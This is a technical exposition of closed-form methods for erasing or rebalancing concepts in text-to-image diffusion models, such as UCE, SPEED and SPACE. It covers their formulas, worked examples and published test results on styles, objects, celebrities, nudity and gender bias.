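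| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 37.50% | 13.89% |
| Object | 92.22% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Fact | 100.00% | 86.67% | 59.17% |

The selected layers clearly influence style, but they seldom control all of it.

LocoEdit then applies a formula like TIME's to only the selected layers. It worked on four of the five models, though it removed less style from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL than from the others. Side effects were small. On 320 prompts about ordinary objects and places, the CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit with LocoEdit and 29.61 after one with DiffQuickFix.

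The team also compared LocoEdit with an edit to all layers, which directly tests whether localisation helps. They published only a few example images, and in some of them editing every layer gave the wrong object or person. This is encouraging for LocoEdit, but it doesn't show how often editing every layer fails, or whether a different λ would have fixed it.

DeepFloyd is the clearest case where finding the right layers did not make the edit work. LocoGen found controlling layers for each prompt, but editing them with LocoEdit produced meaningless images. The team attributes this to the text encoder. In T5, unlike in CLIP, information flows both ways between tokens, so tokens after the subject also carry part of its meaning. But LocoEdit changes the output only for the last subject token.

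The search can narrow to single entries of the attention keys and values. Researchers ranked these entries by how much they differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Setting 50 to 100 of the 1,280 entries to zero removed much of the style. As with GAN units, zeroing more entries removed more of the style but also degraded the image.

### Generators that mix text and image tokens

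Recent diffusion transformers, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, don't have separate cross-attention layers. Instead, they process image and text tokens together in joint attention layers. Each text token still has a key and a value in these layers, so a closed-form edit can change the matrices that compute them.

In FLUX, the memory key doesn't stay fixed as it does in the U-Net, because each layer updates the text tokens using the image tokens. Deeper in the network, the vector for "Van Gogh" depends on the rest of the prompt and on the half-finished image, so the formula can match only an approximation of it. Where text and image tokens share a matrix, an edit would also directly change how the model processes the image.

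*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* tested LocoEdit and UCE, a closed-form method that adds explicit terms for preserved concepts, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. UCE edited the key and value matrices in all attention layers. For LocoEdit, the researchers had to replace the localisation step, LocoGen, because it assumes fixed text embeddings. They set the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell on 100 ordinary captions. This test selected layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. It finds layers that matter for text in general, not for the specific concept being removed.

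The tests also covered Infinity, a model that generates images piece by piece instead of by denoising but still has cross-attention with fixed text embeddings. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier did not recognise the erased concept. The values for unedited models follow from the classifier's accuracy on their images.

| Model | Erased | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
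| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Objects | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Styles | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| FLUX | Objects | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% |
| FLUX | Styles | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Infinity-8B | Objects | 3.6% | 88.7% | 75.4% |
| Infinity-8B | Styles | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% |

Closed-form edits can thus still remove objects from FLUX, at least with UCE. The edits do moderate damage to other objects, which the classifier recognised in 82.3% of images after UCE, compared with 95.3% before. The respectable style-removal results for FLUX are weak evidence that the edits work, because the unedited model draws these styles so poorly that the classifier misses them about as often.

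LocoEdit did much worse than UCE on the two models with joint attention, but better than UCE on Infinity. That fits the idea that localisation works when the text embeddings are fixed, but the two methods also protect other concepts differently, so the comparison isn't a clean test. LocoEdit's success on Infinity also complicates the explanation for the failure on DeepFloyd, since both models use text encoders from the T5 family.

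On prompts that tend to produce nudity, the number of nudity detections in FLUX's images fell from 605 before editing to 335 with LocoEdit and 173 with UCE. FID rose from 21.32 to 26.68 with LocoEdit and 30.71 with UCE, so UCE removed more nudity but also degraded the images more.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, text affects the image through attention keys and values, and also through a single vector, compressed from the prompt, that adjusts processing throughout the network. Editing the attention matrices leaves this second route unchanged. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* therefore proposes BLOCK, which intervenes where text enters the network, before it mixes with the image. BLOCK replaces the layers at both entry points with trained layers in which each token activates only 32 of a large set of features. To erase a concept, it uses a formula to rewrite the outputs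 of the concept's features so that they reproduce the output for an empty token.

BLOCK removed 93.2% of objects and 88.6% of styles from FLUX, and the classifier still recognised other objects in 96.6% of images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed 84.5% of objects and BLOCK removed 68.0%, but UCE preserved other objects less well. Training the replacement layers for FLUX took about 90 minutes, after which each erasure took about a second.

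*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* describes a method for FLUX that leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains an extra attention key for each layer, which draws attention away from the erased concept's tokens and towards a neutral value, such as that of "person". To get the concept's own attention values for training, the method has to run FLUX on an image at a random denoising step, whereas in the older U-Nets the prompt alone would have been enough.

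## Erasing and rebalancing many concepts in one calculation

A company that offers an image generator may want to remove the styles of a hundred artists, make nude images less likely and balance the genders of professions in the same model. TIME works poorly for such lists because its edits interfere with each other. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, edits the same W_K and W_V matrices with a similar formula, but the user also supplies a list of concepts whose outputs should not change.

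### An objective with two lists

Let E be the embeddings to edit and P the embeddings to preserve. UCE looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

Σ_E ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

where W is the original matrix and vᵢ* is the output the user wants for cᵢ. The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets. The second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved. If a name has several tokens, the edit aligns its last token with the last token of the guide concept.

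As with TIME, we set the derivative to zero:

Σ_E (W′cᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + Σ_P (W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Writing A for Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ and B for Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ, and collecting the terms that contain W′, gives

W′ = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + WB)(A + B)⁻¹

Subtracting W shows the change itself:

W′ − W = Σ_E (vᵢ* − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀ (A + B)⁻¹

The preserved concepts appear only inside the inverse, where their term B takes the place of TIME's λI. B penalizes change mainly in the directions that the preserved embeddings use, whereas λI penalizes it equally in all directions.

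Suppose the user erases one name and preserves another, and their embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The table shows how far each output moves, as a share of the change intended for the erased name. Both columns use λ = 0.1.

| Embedding | Similarity to the erased name | Similarity to the preserved name | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased name | 1 | 0.6 | 91% | 87% |
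| Preserved name | 0.6 | 1 | 55% | 7% |
| Unlisted, very like the preserved name | 0.6 | 0.92 | 55% | 13% |
| Unlisted, less like it | 0.6 | 0.36 | 55% | 52% |

UCE protects the preserved name almost completely and weakens the erasure only slightly. It also protects a name that closely resembles the preserved one. The final name is just as close to the erased one but gains almost no protection, because nothing on the preservation list is much like it.

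### Directions that belong to no word

The formula works only if A + B has an inverse. Each embedding contributes one product ccᵀ, which raises the rank of A + B by at most one. Text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so if the two lists together contain fewer than 768 embeddings, A + B maps some direction to zero. The objective then doesn't constrain what W′ does in that direction, so infinitely many choices of W′ minimize it.

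Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial inputs to the preserved list. Each has a single nonzero entry, in a different position, and doesn't correspond to any word. Preserving the output for one of them means keeping one column of W unchanged. The products of these inputs with their own transposes add up to the identity matrix I, so with a weight of λ the matrix to invert becomes A + B + λI, which always has an inverse.

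If the user preserves nothing else, B disappears and the formula is the same as TIME's. TIME is therefore the special case of UCE whose preserved list contains only directions that don't correspond to any word. If the list instead covers most of what the model has words for, the formula becomes that of MEMIT, an earlier method for changing many facts in a language model at once.

The main equation in the UCE paper omits λI. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) include it in *SPEED* and give the edited and preserved concepts separate weights. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also treats it as a third term of the objective, which both helps preservation and makes the inverse possible.

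With a positive λ, UCE nearly always leaves some error on the preserved concepts, because real text embeddings overlap. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that this error can never reach zero, but that can't be right in general, since the error is exactly zero if every preserved embedding is orthogonal to every edited one. Their own method avoids the error by confining the change to directions orthogonal to the preserved embeddings.

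### Three kinds of target

UCE uses the same formula for all its edits and changes only the target vᵢ*.

To erase an artist, the edit uses a guide concept's output as the target for the artist's name. The name "Kelly McKernan", for example, gets the attention keys and values of "art".

Moderating a concept such as "nudity" means replacing its output with the output for the empty prompt. This is mathematically the same as erasure with an empty guide, and Gandikota and colleagues also mention the empty prompt as an option for erasing artists' styles.

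To rebalance a profession, UCE keeps the profession's own output and adds some of the output for each attribute:

vᵢ* = W(cᵢ + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p)

Here a₁ to a_p are the embeddings of attributes such as "female" and "male", and the numbers α₁ to α_p set how much of each to add. Because the target can include any number of attributes, it also suits characteristics with more than two categories, such as race. TIME could only move "a CEO" towards a single target, such as "a female CEO".

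The choice of guide seems to have only a small effect on erasure. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared guides for erasing five objects. With a related guide, such as "dog" for "cat", a classifier still recognised the erased object in 4.6% of images. With a random guide the figure was 6.2%, and with the empty prompt 7.4%. When they erased 100 celebrities, the guide "car" worked almost as well as "person". They ran these tests with their own method, which rotates the matrix instead of adding to it, so the results for UCE could differ.

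### Ten objects

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one per edited model, and compared UCE with ESD-u, which fine-tunes the parts of the U-Net outside cross-attention. The table gives the share of images in which ResNet-50 recognised the object.

| Object | Unedited | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 1.4% | 23.8% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
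| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 8.4% | 54.2% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Classes not erased, average | 78.2% | 79.8% | 63.2% |

The erasure almost always worked for eight of the ten classes. It worked less well for churches and garbage trucks, and the team doesn't explain why. The two-word name can't be the whole reason for garbage trucks, because golf balls and gas pumps also have two-word names and were erased. ESD-u removed the crosses and tinted windows of churches but left the buildings.

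Recognition of the other classes stayed close to its original level. It fell after only one of the ten edits, the erasure of chain saws, from 79.6% to 76.1%. Erasing all ten classes together reduced their recognition to 4.0% but lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only slightly, from 31.32 to 31.02.

This experiment used no preserved concepts, so the formula was the same as TIME's. The results show that a closed-form edit with an erasure target can remove an object cleanly, but they don't measure the benefit of the preserved list. The ten classes are also very different from each other. The embeddings of a tench and a French horn probably overlap little, so we expect little spillover between them.

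Sun and colleagues tested UCE on classes that are more alike, including cats and dogs, and cars and trucks. The erasure was less complete than in the original test. CLIP still assigned about 13.5% of images to the erased class on average, with a high of 40% for airplanes. But the other nine classes, including those similar to the erased one, remained almost as recognisable as before, at 98.4% compared with 98.6%.

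### Half of the nudity remains

On the 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, UCE reduced nudity detections by 49% and ESD-u reduced them by 64%. ESD-x, a variant that fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, performed much like UCE, which suggests that editing only those layers limits the reduction.

In exchange, UCE changed ordinary images less. Their LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.12 with UCE, 0.18 with ESD-x and 0.23 with ESD-u.

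Many of these prompts never mention nudity, which puts methods that depend on naming the concept at a disadvantage. An edit to the word "nudity" can affect these prompts only to the extent that their embeddings resemble that word's embedding.

A retest by Sun and colleagues gave a similar result. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of prompts that produced sexual content fell from 52% to 24%. On FLUX it fell from 44% to 30%, a much smaller reduction than in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. The two teams counted different things and edited different parts of FLUX. Sun and colleagues followed the official version of UCE, which changes certain embedding layers instead of the attention matrices.

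### From one artist to a thousand

Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists' names, erased some and preserved the rest. They then generated images for 30,000 ordinary captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
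| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The model still works after 100 erasures. The styles of other artists change after about 300, and at 500 the model's output is badly degraded even for captions unrelated to art.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* suggests that a model needs a "critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities. A simpler possibility is that the erased names take up too many of the embeddings' 768 dimensions. Erasing 500 names could take up as many as 500 of them, and an unrelated word such as "dog" would then have a large component in the directions that the edit redirects to "art". Erasing 500 invented names that belong to no artist would help to decide between the two explanations.

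The number of preserved artists also falls as the number of erased artists rises, so the table can't separate their effects. Once the lists total 1,000 names, there are more conditions than dimensions, so in general no matrix can satisfy every condition exactly.

These numbers measure damage, while the evidence that the styles disappeared consists mainly of example pictures, which look convincing. Li and colleagues tested the erasure of Van Gogh's style with 30 longer prompts, and the CLIP score between image and prompt barely fell, from 28.75 to 28.10. Erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy lowered it from 28.51 to 23.19. The style prompts also contain phrases like "bold strokes", which would keep the score up, but two other closed-form methods lowered it to about 26.3 on the same prompts. With one short prompt, however, Sun and colleagues found UCE the third most effective of eight methods for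 erasing Van Gogh's style. Whether UCE fully removes a style may therefore depend on the rest of the prompt, and it is a separate, harder question whether other text can bring the style back.

### How many artists to preserve

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, varied the number they preserved, and measured LPIPS on 100 artists who were on neither list. The edit had almost no effect on these 100 artists' styles when the preserved list had 500 or more names, but changed them more when the list was shorter.

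This fits the worked example, because an unlisted artist is protected by resembling someone on the list, and a longer list is more likely to include a close match. It also means that the good results for small numbers of erasures depend partly on someone compiling a long list, so anyone who wants to erase ten artists should expect to name 500 others.

That list becomes harder to fill as more artists ask to be removed. Gandikota and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,800 artists whose styles diffusion models can imitate. If a third of them opted out, the number of erasures would exceed the number at which the model broke down.

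### A hundred celebrities, tested twice

Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested UCE on celebrities, using its default settings and nearly the same procedure. They erased 10, 50 or 100 people, with 100 others as the ones to keep, and ran a program that recognises celebrities on the images. The two teams found opposite failures:

| Celebrities erased | Li: erased, still recognised | Li: kept, recognised | Sun: erased, still recognised | Sun: kept, recognised |
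|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 71.2% | 2.5% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 38.9% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% |

Before the edit, the program recognised the celebrities to be kept in 89.7% of images in Li's test and 97.5% in Sun's.

In Li's test the recognition rate fell to zero, but this means very little because the model could hardly draw anyone. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5 after 50 erasures. In Sun's test the model stayed usable, with a CLIP score of 25.2 even after 100 erasures, but most of the erased celebrities were still recognisable.

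Neither paper explains the disagreement. The "default settings" in the two experiments may have given different weights to the edited and preserved concepts, which would explain the pattern. A heavy weight on the edited concepts forces the erasure through regardless of the damage it does, while a heavy weight on the preserved ones blocks it.

Both results are worse than the original result for 100 artists. A likely cause is the shorter preserved list, which had at most 100 names for the celebrities, compared with 900 for the artists. Photographs of film stars may also be harder to separate than painting styles, or the recognition program may be stricter than the measures used for artists. The claim that UCE can safely erase 100 concepts holds for one kind of concept with one long preserved list, and shouldn't be generalized.

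### One calculation or many

The formula handles all edits together, but removal requests may arrive over months. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* compares both cases by erasing up to ten styles from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two versions of Infinity. A combined score for erasure and preservation dropped sharply when UCE erased the styles one after another. Erasing the same styles in a single calculation lowered the score less, although it still fell as the number of styles grew.

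As with TIME, distortions build up from one edit to the next, and UCE treats the distorted outputs as the ones to preserve. The new calculation leaves out previously erased concepts unless the user adds them again.

An operator can avoid the problem by adding each new request to the full list and redoing the calculation from the original weights, but only if they still have those weights. The calculation takes about half a second per concept on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, so repeating it is quick, though it needs 8 to 10 gigabytes of additional memory.

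### Balancing professions round by round

No formula gives the right amounts α₁ to α_p for a profession, because they depend on how the whole model turns attention values into pictures. Gandikota and colleagues find them by trial:

1. Generate test images for every profession on the edit list, and let CLIP count how often each attribute appears.
2. If every attribute is within 5 percentage points of the wanted share, move the profession to the preserved list.
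3. For the other professions, change the amounts in proportion to the remaining gap.
4. Recompute W_K and W_V with the UCE formula, and return to step 1 until the edit list is empty.

(The published pseudocode subtracts the wanted share from the current one, which would push in the wrong direction unless the step size is negative.)

This procedure addresses both problems that TIME had with joint edits. Each profession gets its own amounts instead of sharing a single λ, and a finished profession has some protection against later edits. The drawback is that rebalancing is no longer a pure closed-form edit. Computing the formula takes less than a minute, but every round needs a new batch of images.

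The team used 250 images per profession to measure how far the split between men and women was from equal, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the TIME experiments.

| Profession | Unedited | TIME | TIME with a preserved list | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
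| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Counsellor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average of 35 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The average deviation fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or from a split of about 84/16 to about 61/39. Comparison with the middle columns shows that adding a preserved list to TIME lowered the deviation from 0.44 to 0.31, and the new targets and repeated adjustment lowered it by a further 0.09.

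Three professions became less balanced. Clerks went from 0.10 to 0.23, writers from 0.15 to 0.31 and counsellors from 0.06 to 0.40, a split of about 70 to 30. Counsellors started within 5 percentage points of balance, so the procedure should have moved them to the preserved list in the first round. Either the test images gave a wrong estimate or being on the list did not protect them from later edits, so the paper's statement that the procedure "eliminates the mutual effect between concepts" is too strong.

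The procedure stops when the deviation is below 0.10, but the final average is 0.22. With 250 images per profession, chance alone would add only about 0.05, so some of the balance reached during the adjustment must be lost later, through interference or because the final images differ from the test images.

Gandikota and colleagues also made all three kinds of edit in one model. The gender deviation was then 0.27 instead of 0.22, so the other edits interfered slightly. Nudity fell by 58% instead of 49%, perhaps because a larger edit changes the outputs for all prompts more.

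For race, the team shows pictures with a wider range of people but gives no numbers, because it considers classifying race from images too unreliable. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attempts to measure it on a scale where 0 is balance. UCE reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.317 to 0.028 but the racial discrepancy only from 0.387 to 0.254. UCE can target several attributes at once, but these results suggest it comes much closer to balance when there are only two, as with gender.

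### Biases that come with the attributes

The vectors that UCE adds to correct one bias can introduce another. Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 images for each of several short prompts. Men appeared in 48% of the images for "a black person" and 96% of those for "a native american person". An edit that adds the Native American attribute to "doctor" to vary the race of doctors will therefore probably also increase the proportion of men.

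The same happens with words that seem unrelated to gender. The prompt "person" produced 50% men and "successful person" produced 88%. After a user rebalances "doctor", "successful doctor" may still produce mostly men, because the adjective adds its own bias, which the edit didn't change.

The team concludes that an edit should consider attributes jointly. Adding "female" and "male" to the attributes would help balance the overall numbers, but the procedure as described checks each attribute separately. It could stop once the model draws equal numbers of men and women and of each racial group, even if every Native American doctor it draws is a man.

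## Keeping other concepts intact when one is erased

UCE minimises a sum of errors, so some error usually remains on the preserved concepts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this to fitting a line through scattered points, where the line with the smallest total error need not pass through any of them.

They also calculate the side effect of editing a single embedding c. The output for a preserved embedding p moves along the same line as the output for c, and the ratio of the two movements is

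(cᵀN⁻¹p) / (cᵀN⁻¹c), with N = ccᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the preserved embeddings. In practice N also includes λI. In the earlier example of two names with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the erased name moved by 87% and the preserved one by 7%, a ratio of 0.08. A shift that small may not show in a picture, but the shifts from many erasures can add up.

Putting more weight on the preserved concepts lowers the ratio but never brings it to zero when λ is positive. Two newer methods, SPEED and the double projection, therefore remove preservation from the sum and make it a constraint on the new matrix. A third, SPACE, keeps the sum and adds a penalty that sets most of the matrix's entries to zero.

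### Changes orthogonal to the preserved list

SPEED is the method of Li and colleagues. Put the preserved embeddings in the columns of a matrix C₀. Adding Δ to W leaves all their outputs unchanged if ΔC₀ = 0, which means that every row of Δ is orthogonal to every preserved embedding. The directions orthogonal to the whole list form its null space. SPEED computes a matrix P that projects onto the null space, and it allows only changes of the form ΔP. It then minimises

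‖(W + ΔP)C₁ − WC_*‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where C₁ holds the embeddings to erase and C_* those of their guide concepts. The error on the preserved concepts no longer appears, because it is zero by construction. The solution is

ΔP = W(C_* − C₁)C₁ᵀP (C₁C₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

SPEED takes the concepts to erase, a guide for each and a list of concepts to preserve, and computes a new W_V for every cross-attention layer. It leaves W_K unchanged. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, editing both matrices removed very slightly more of it than editing W_V alone, but disturbed four other artists' styles considerably more. SPEED took 3.8 seconds to erase ten celebrities and 5.0 seconds to erase a hundred, while UCE took 1.5 and 2.1 seconds.

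### A bystander that moves more than the target

Suppose an edit should change the output for c = (0.6, 0.8) but not for p = (1, 0). The matrix added to the weights must have the form u dᵀ, where u is the change wanted in c's output and d is orthogonal to p, and therefore a multiple of (0, 1). For c's output to change by exactly u, dᵀc must be 1, so d = (0, 1.25).

The table compares this edit with TIME and UCE, both at λ = 0.1. It leaves out SPEED's penalty ‖ΔP‖², which would shrink every number in the last column by the same factor.

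| Embedding | TIME | UCE | Null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, (0.6, 0.8) | 91% | 87% | 100% |
| Preserved, (1, 0) | 55% | 7% | 0% |
| Unlisted, close to the preserved one, (0.96, 0.28) | 73% | 36% | 35% |
| Unlisted, (0, 1) | 73% | 104% | 125% |

The last embedding isn't on any list, yet it moves further than the one the user wanted to edit. Because p is protected, the edit can't use the part of c that overlaps with p. The rest of c must produce the whole change, so any embedding with a component in that remaining direction moves too.

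The effect grows as the erased and preserved concepts become more alike. If c has length 1 and its cosine similarity to the nearest combination of preserved embeddings is s, then d has length 1/√(1 − s²). An unlisted embedding of length 1 can shift by up to that many times the intended change. This factor is 1.25 at a similarity of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Exactly preserving a concept very similar to the erased one can therefore cause large changes to unlisted concepts.

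### When the list fills the space

A long list of preserved concepts can leave no null space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 768 independent embeddings fill every dimension. Li and colleagues started from longer lists, with 1,734 artists for styles and 1,352 fictional characters for cartoon figures. SPEED then treats a direction as free if the preserved embeddings have only a small component along it, so the protection is no longer exact. Zhang and colleagues allow the same approximation in their method, and prove that the error on a listed concept is at most proportional to the strength of the strongest direction ignored.

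SPEED also shortens the list of concepts to protect. It first computes the edit with no protection, measures how far each listed concept's output would move, and drops those that would move less than average. It then adds slightly shifted copies of the remaining embeddings to cover nearby ones. Finally, it requires the outputs for the start marker and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, because every image depends on them.

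These steps matter more than the null space. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and measured the effect on the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio. FID here compares images from before and after the edit, so zero would mean no change.

| Method | Average FID for the other four artists |
|---|---|
| UCE | 44.5 |
| Null space only | 50.4 |
| With exact conditions on the start marker and empty prompt | 48.2 |
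| With a shorter list as well | 38.0 |
| With shifted copies as well (SPEED) | 29.4 |

The null space alone did more damage than UCE. Most of SPEED's advantage in this test came from choosing which concepts to protect.

### Projecting twice

The method of Zhang and colleagues also projects onto the null space, but before that it can use a projection to choose the guide. The user names several acceptable concepts, and the guide becomes the combination of them that lies closest to the erased embedding:

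c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc

The columns of S are the acceptable embeddings, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which works even if some columns are redundant. A closer guide should require a smaller change to the weights.

The change itself is

ΔW = W(c* − c)xᵀU₂ᵀ / ‖x‖², with x = U₂ᵀc

where the columns of U₂ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the null space. In the two-dimensional example, U₂ is (0, 1) and x is 0.8, which gives the direction (0, 1.25) again. If the erased embedding is itself a combination of preserved ones, x is zero and no edit is possible.

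The calculation produces a new version of each edited matrix in a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Most of the team's experiments used a single guide per concept, so only the null-space projection was active. The team tried a combined guide when erasing churches from FLUX. With "factory" as the guide, a classifier still recognised 12% of the churches, and with "tower" and "factory" together it recognised 3%. This result is encouraging but covers only one concept.

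In theory, this edit leaves every listed concept unchanged. But when the team erased one of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of the other nine fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. Their explanation is that a word's embedding depends on its position and the words around it. The list contains an embedding of "church", but the prompt "An image of Church" produces a slightly different one, which the edit isn't guaranteed to preserve.

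On FLUX, the edit was applied to the embedding layer instead, where a word has the same vector in every prompt. Recognition of the other classes fell by only 0.6 points. Images of those classes still changed, with an average LPIPS of 0.058 compared with 0.118 for UCE. If the listed words were exactly preserved, the edit must have changed something else in the prompts, perhaps words that were not on the list.

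### Setting most of the matrix to zero

*Empty SPACE* starts from a different complaint, that closed-form edits barely erase styles from Stable Diffusion XL. The W_K and W_V matrices of that model have about 340 million entries, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. SPACE keeps the UCE objective, here written L(W), and adds the sum of the absolute values of all entries:

L(W) + λ Σ|w|

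This λ is separate from the one in UCE. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so no single formula gives the minimum. SPACE approaches it by repeating

W ← T(θ − γ∇L(θ))

Here θ is the current matrix plus a fraction of its last change, and γ is a step size computed from the embeddings. The function T moves every entry towards zero by λγ and stops at zero. If λγ is 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and an entry of −0.05 becomes 0.

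The method takes the same inputs as UCE, plus the new λ. For Stable Diffusion XL, it outputs matrices in which 80% to 90% of the entries are zero, so they compress from 630 to about 190 megabytes. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes.

The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised each style after Van Gogh's was erased from Stable Diffusion XL.

| Style | Unedited | UCE | SPEED | SPACE |
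|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 92% | 72% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 96% | 74% |
| Hokusai | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SPACE erased more of Van Gogh than the other two did, but it erased even more of Picasso. This is probably because the penalty applies to the entries of W and not to the change in them. It removes weights that other prompts rely on, whether or not they relate to Van Gogh. The damage is also erratic. When SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, CLIP still recognised Picasso in 92% of images.

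A test on Juggernaut-XL, a variant of the same model, shows the trade-off more directly. Raising λ from 0.025 to 0.04 lowered the number of images with nudity from 48 to 19. It also raised the distance between old and new images for other prompts, on a measure similar to FID, from 0.004 to 0.011. UCE left 55 images with nudity, with a distance of 0.004.

### Damage near the erased concept and far from it

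Li and colleagues measured the side effects of UCE and SPEED on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same before-and-after FID. The number of images differs between concepts, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Erased | Images checked | UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| Snoopy | Hello Kitty | 27.9 | 21.7 |
| Snoopy | Ordinary captions | 22.2 | 20.0 |
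| Snoopy, Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob | Hello Kitty | 38.2 | 26.2 |
| Snoopy, Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob | Ordinary captions | 28.7 | 25.0 |
| Van Gogh | Monet | 40.5 | 16.9 |
| Van Gogh | Ordinary captions | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| Picasso | Monet | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 celebrities | Ordinary captions | 83.8 | 30.0 |
| 100 celebrities | Ordinary captions | 185.5 | 45.0 |

The two methods perform similarly when erasing a single cartoon character, and the gap widens as more concepts are erased. SPEED does not always preserve other concepts better, although the paper states that it "consistently achieves the lowest FIDs across all non-target concepts". When Picasso was erased, SPEED disturbed Monet more than UCE did, and the same was true of Picasso when Monet was erased.

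SPEED's better preservation doesn't seem to come from erasing less. Its CLIP score for Snoopy was about the same as UCE's, and its score for Van Gogh was lower, which suggests stronger erasure. Thirty people who looked at images for the three erased cartoon characters judged the character gone in 98.5% of their votes.

The celebrity test gives the clearest comparison between listed and unlisted concepts. The 100 people tested were the same 100 on the preserved list. With SPEED, the recognition program identified 89.1% of them after 10 erasures and 85.5% after 100, close to the original 89.7%. Over the same range, the FID on ordinary captions, which were not on the list, rose from 30 to 45. We would expect this difference from the two-dimensional example, but the example can't show that the same effect caused it.

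Zhang and colleagues erased one object class at a time and counted what a classifier recognised. They measured damage as the average fall, in percentage points, in recognition of the other nine classes.

| Model | UCE: target still recognised | UCE: damage | Double projection: target still recognised | Double projection: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7.8% | 6.7 | 0.8% | 2.4 |
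| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.5% | 5.1 | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| FLUX | 23.9% | 2.2 | 1.0% | 0.6 |

(The paper's text gives UCE's damage on FLUX as 23.9%, but its own table shows that this is the share of targets still recognised.)

### One baseline, several scores

UCE looks much worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues than in its original paper. In the original paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased golf balls almost completely and found no average loss in the other classes. Zhang and colleagues found that 56% of golf balls remained and that other classes lost up to 20.8 points.

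The paper traces the failure to UCE editing only the last token of a name, so that it replaces "ball" with "sphere" but leaves "golf" unchanged. Editing every token of "cassette player" lowered the share still recognised from 12% to 2%, and the damage to other concepts from 20.8 to 16.2 points. (The paper attributes these figures to golf balls, but they match its results for cassette players.) Editing only the last token therefore explains much of the failed erasure but little of the damage.

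It can't be the whole explanation, since golf balls did disappear in the original test. The guide probably mattered too, because a "golf sphere" still looks like a golf ball. Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring by counting "tape player" as a correct answer for "cassette player", which raised recognition in the unedited model from 15.6% in the original test to 78%.

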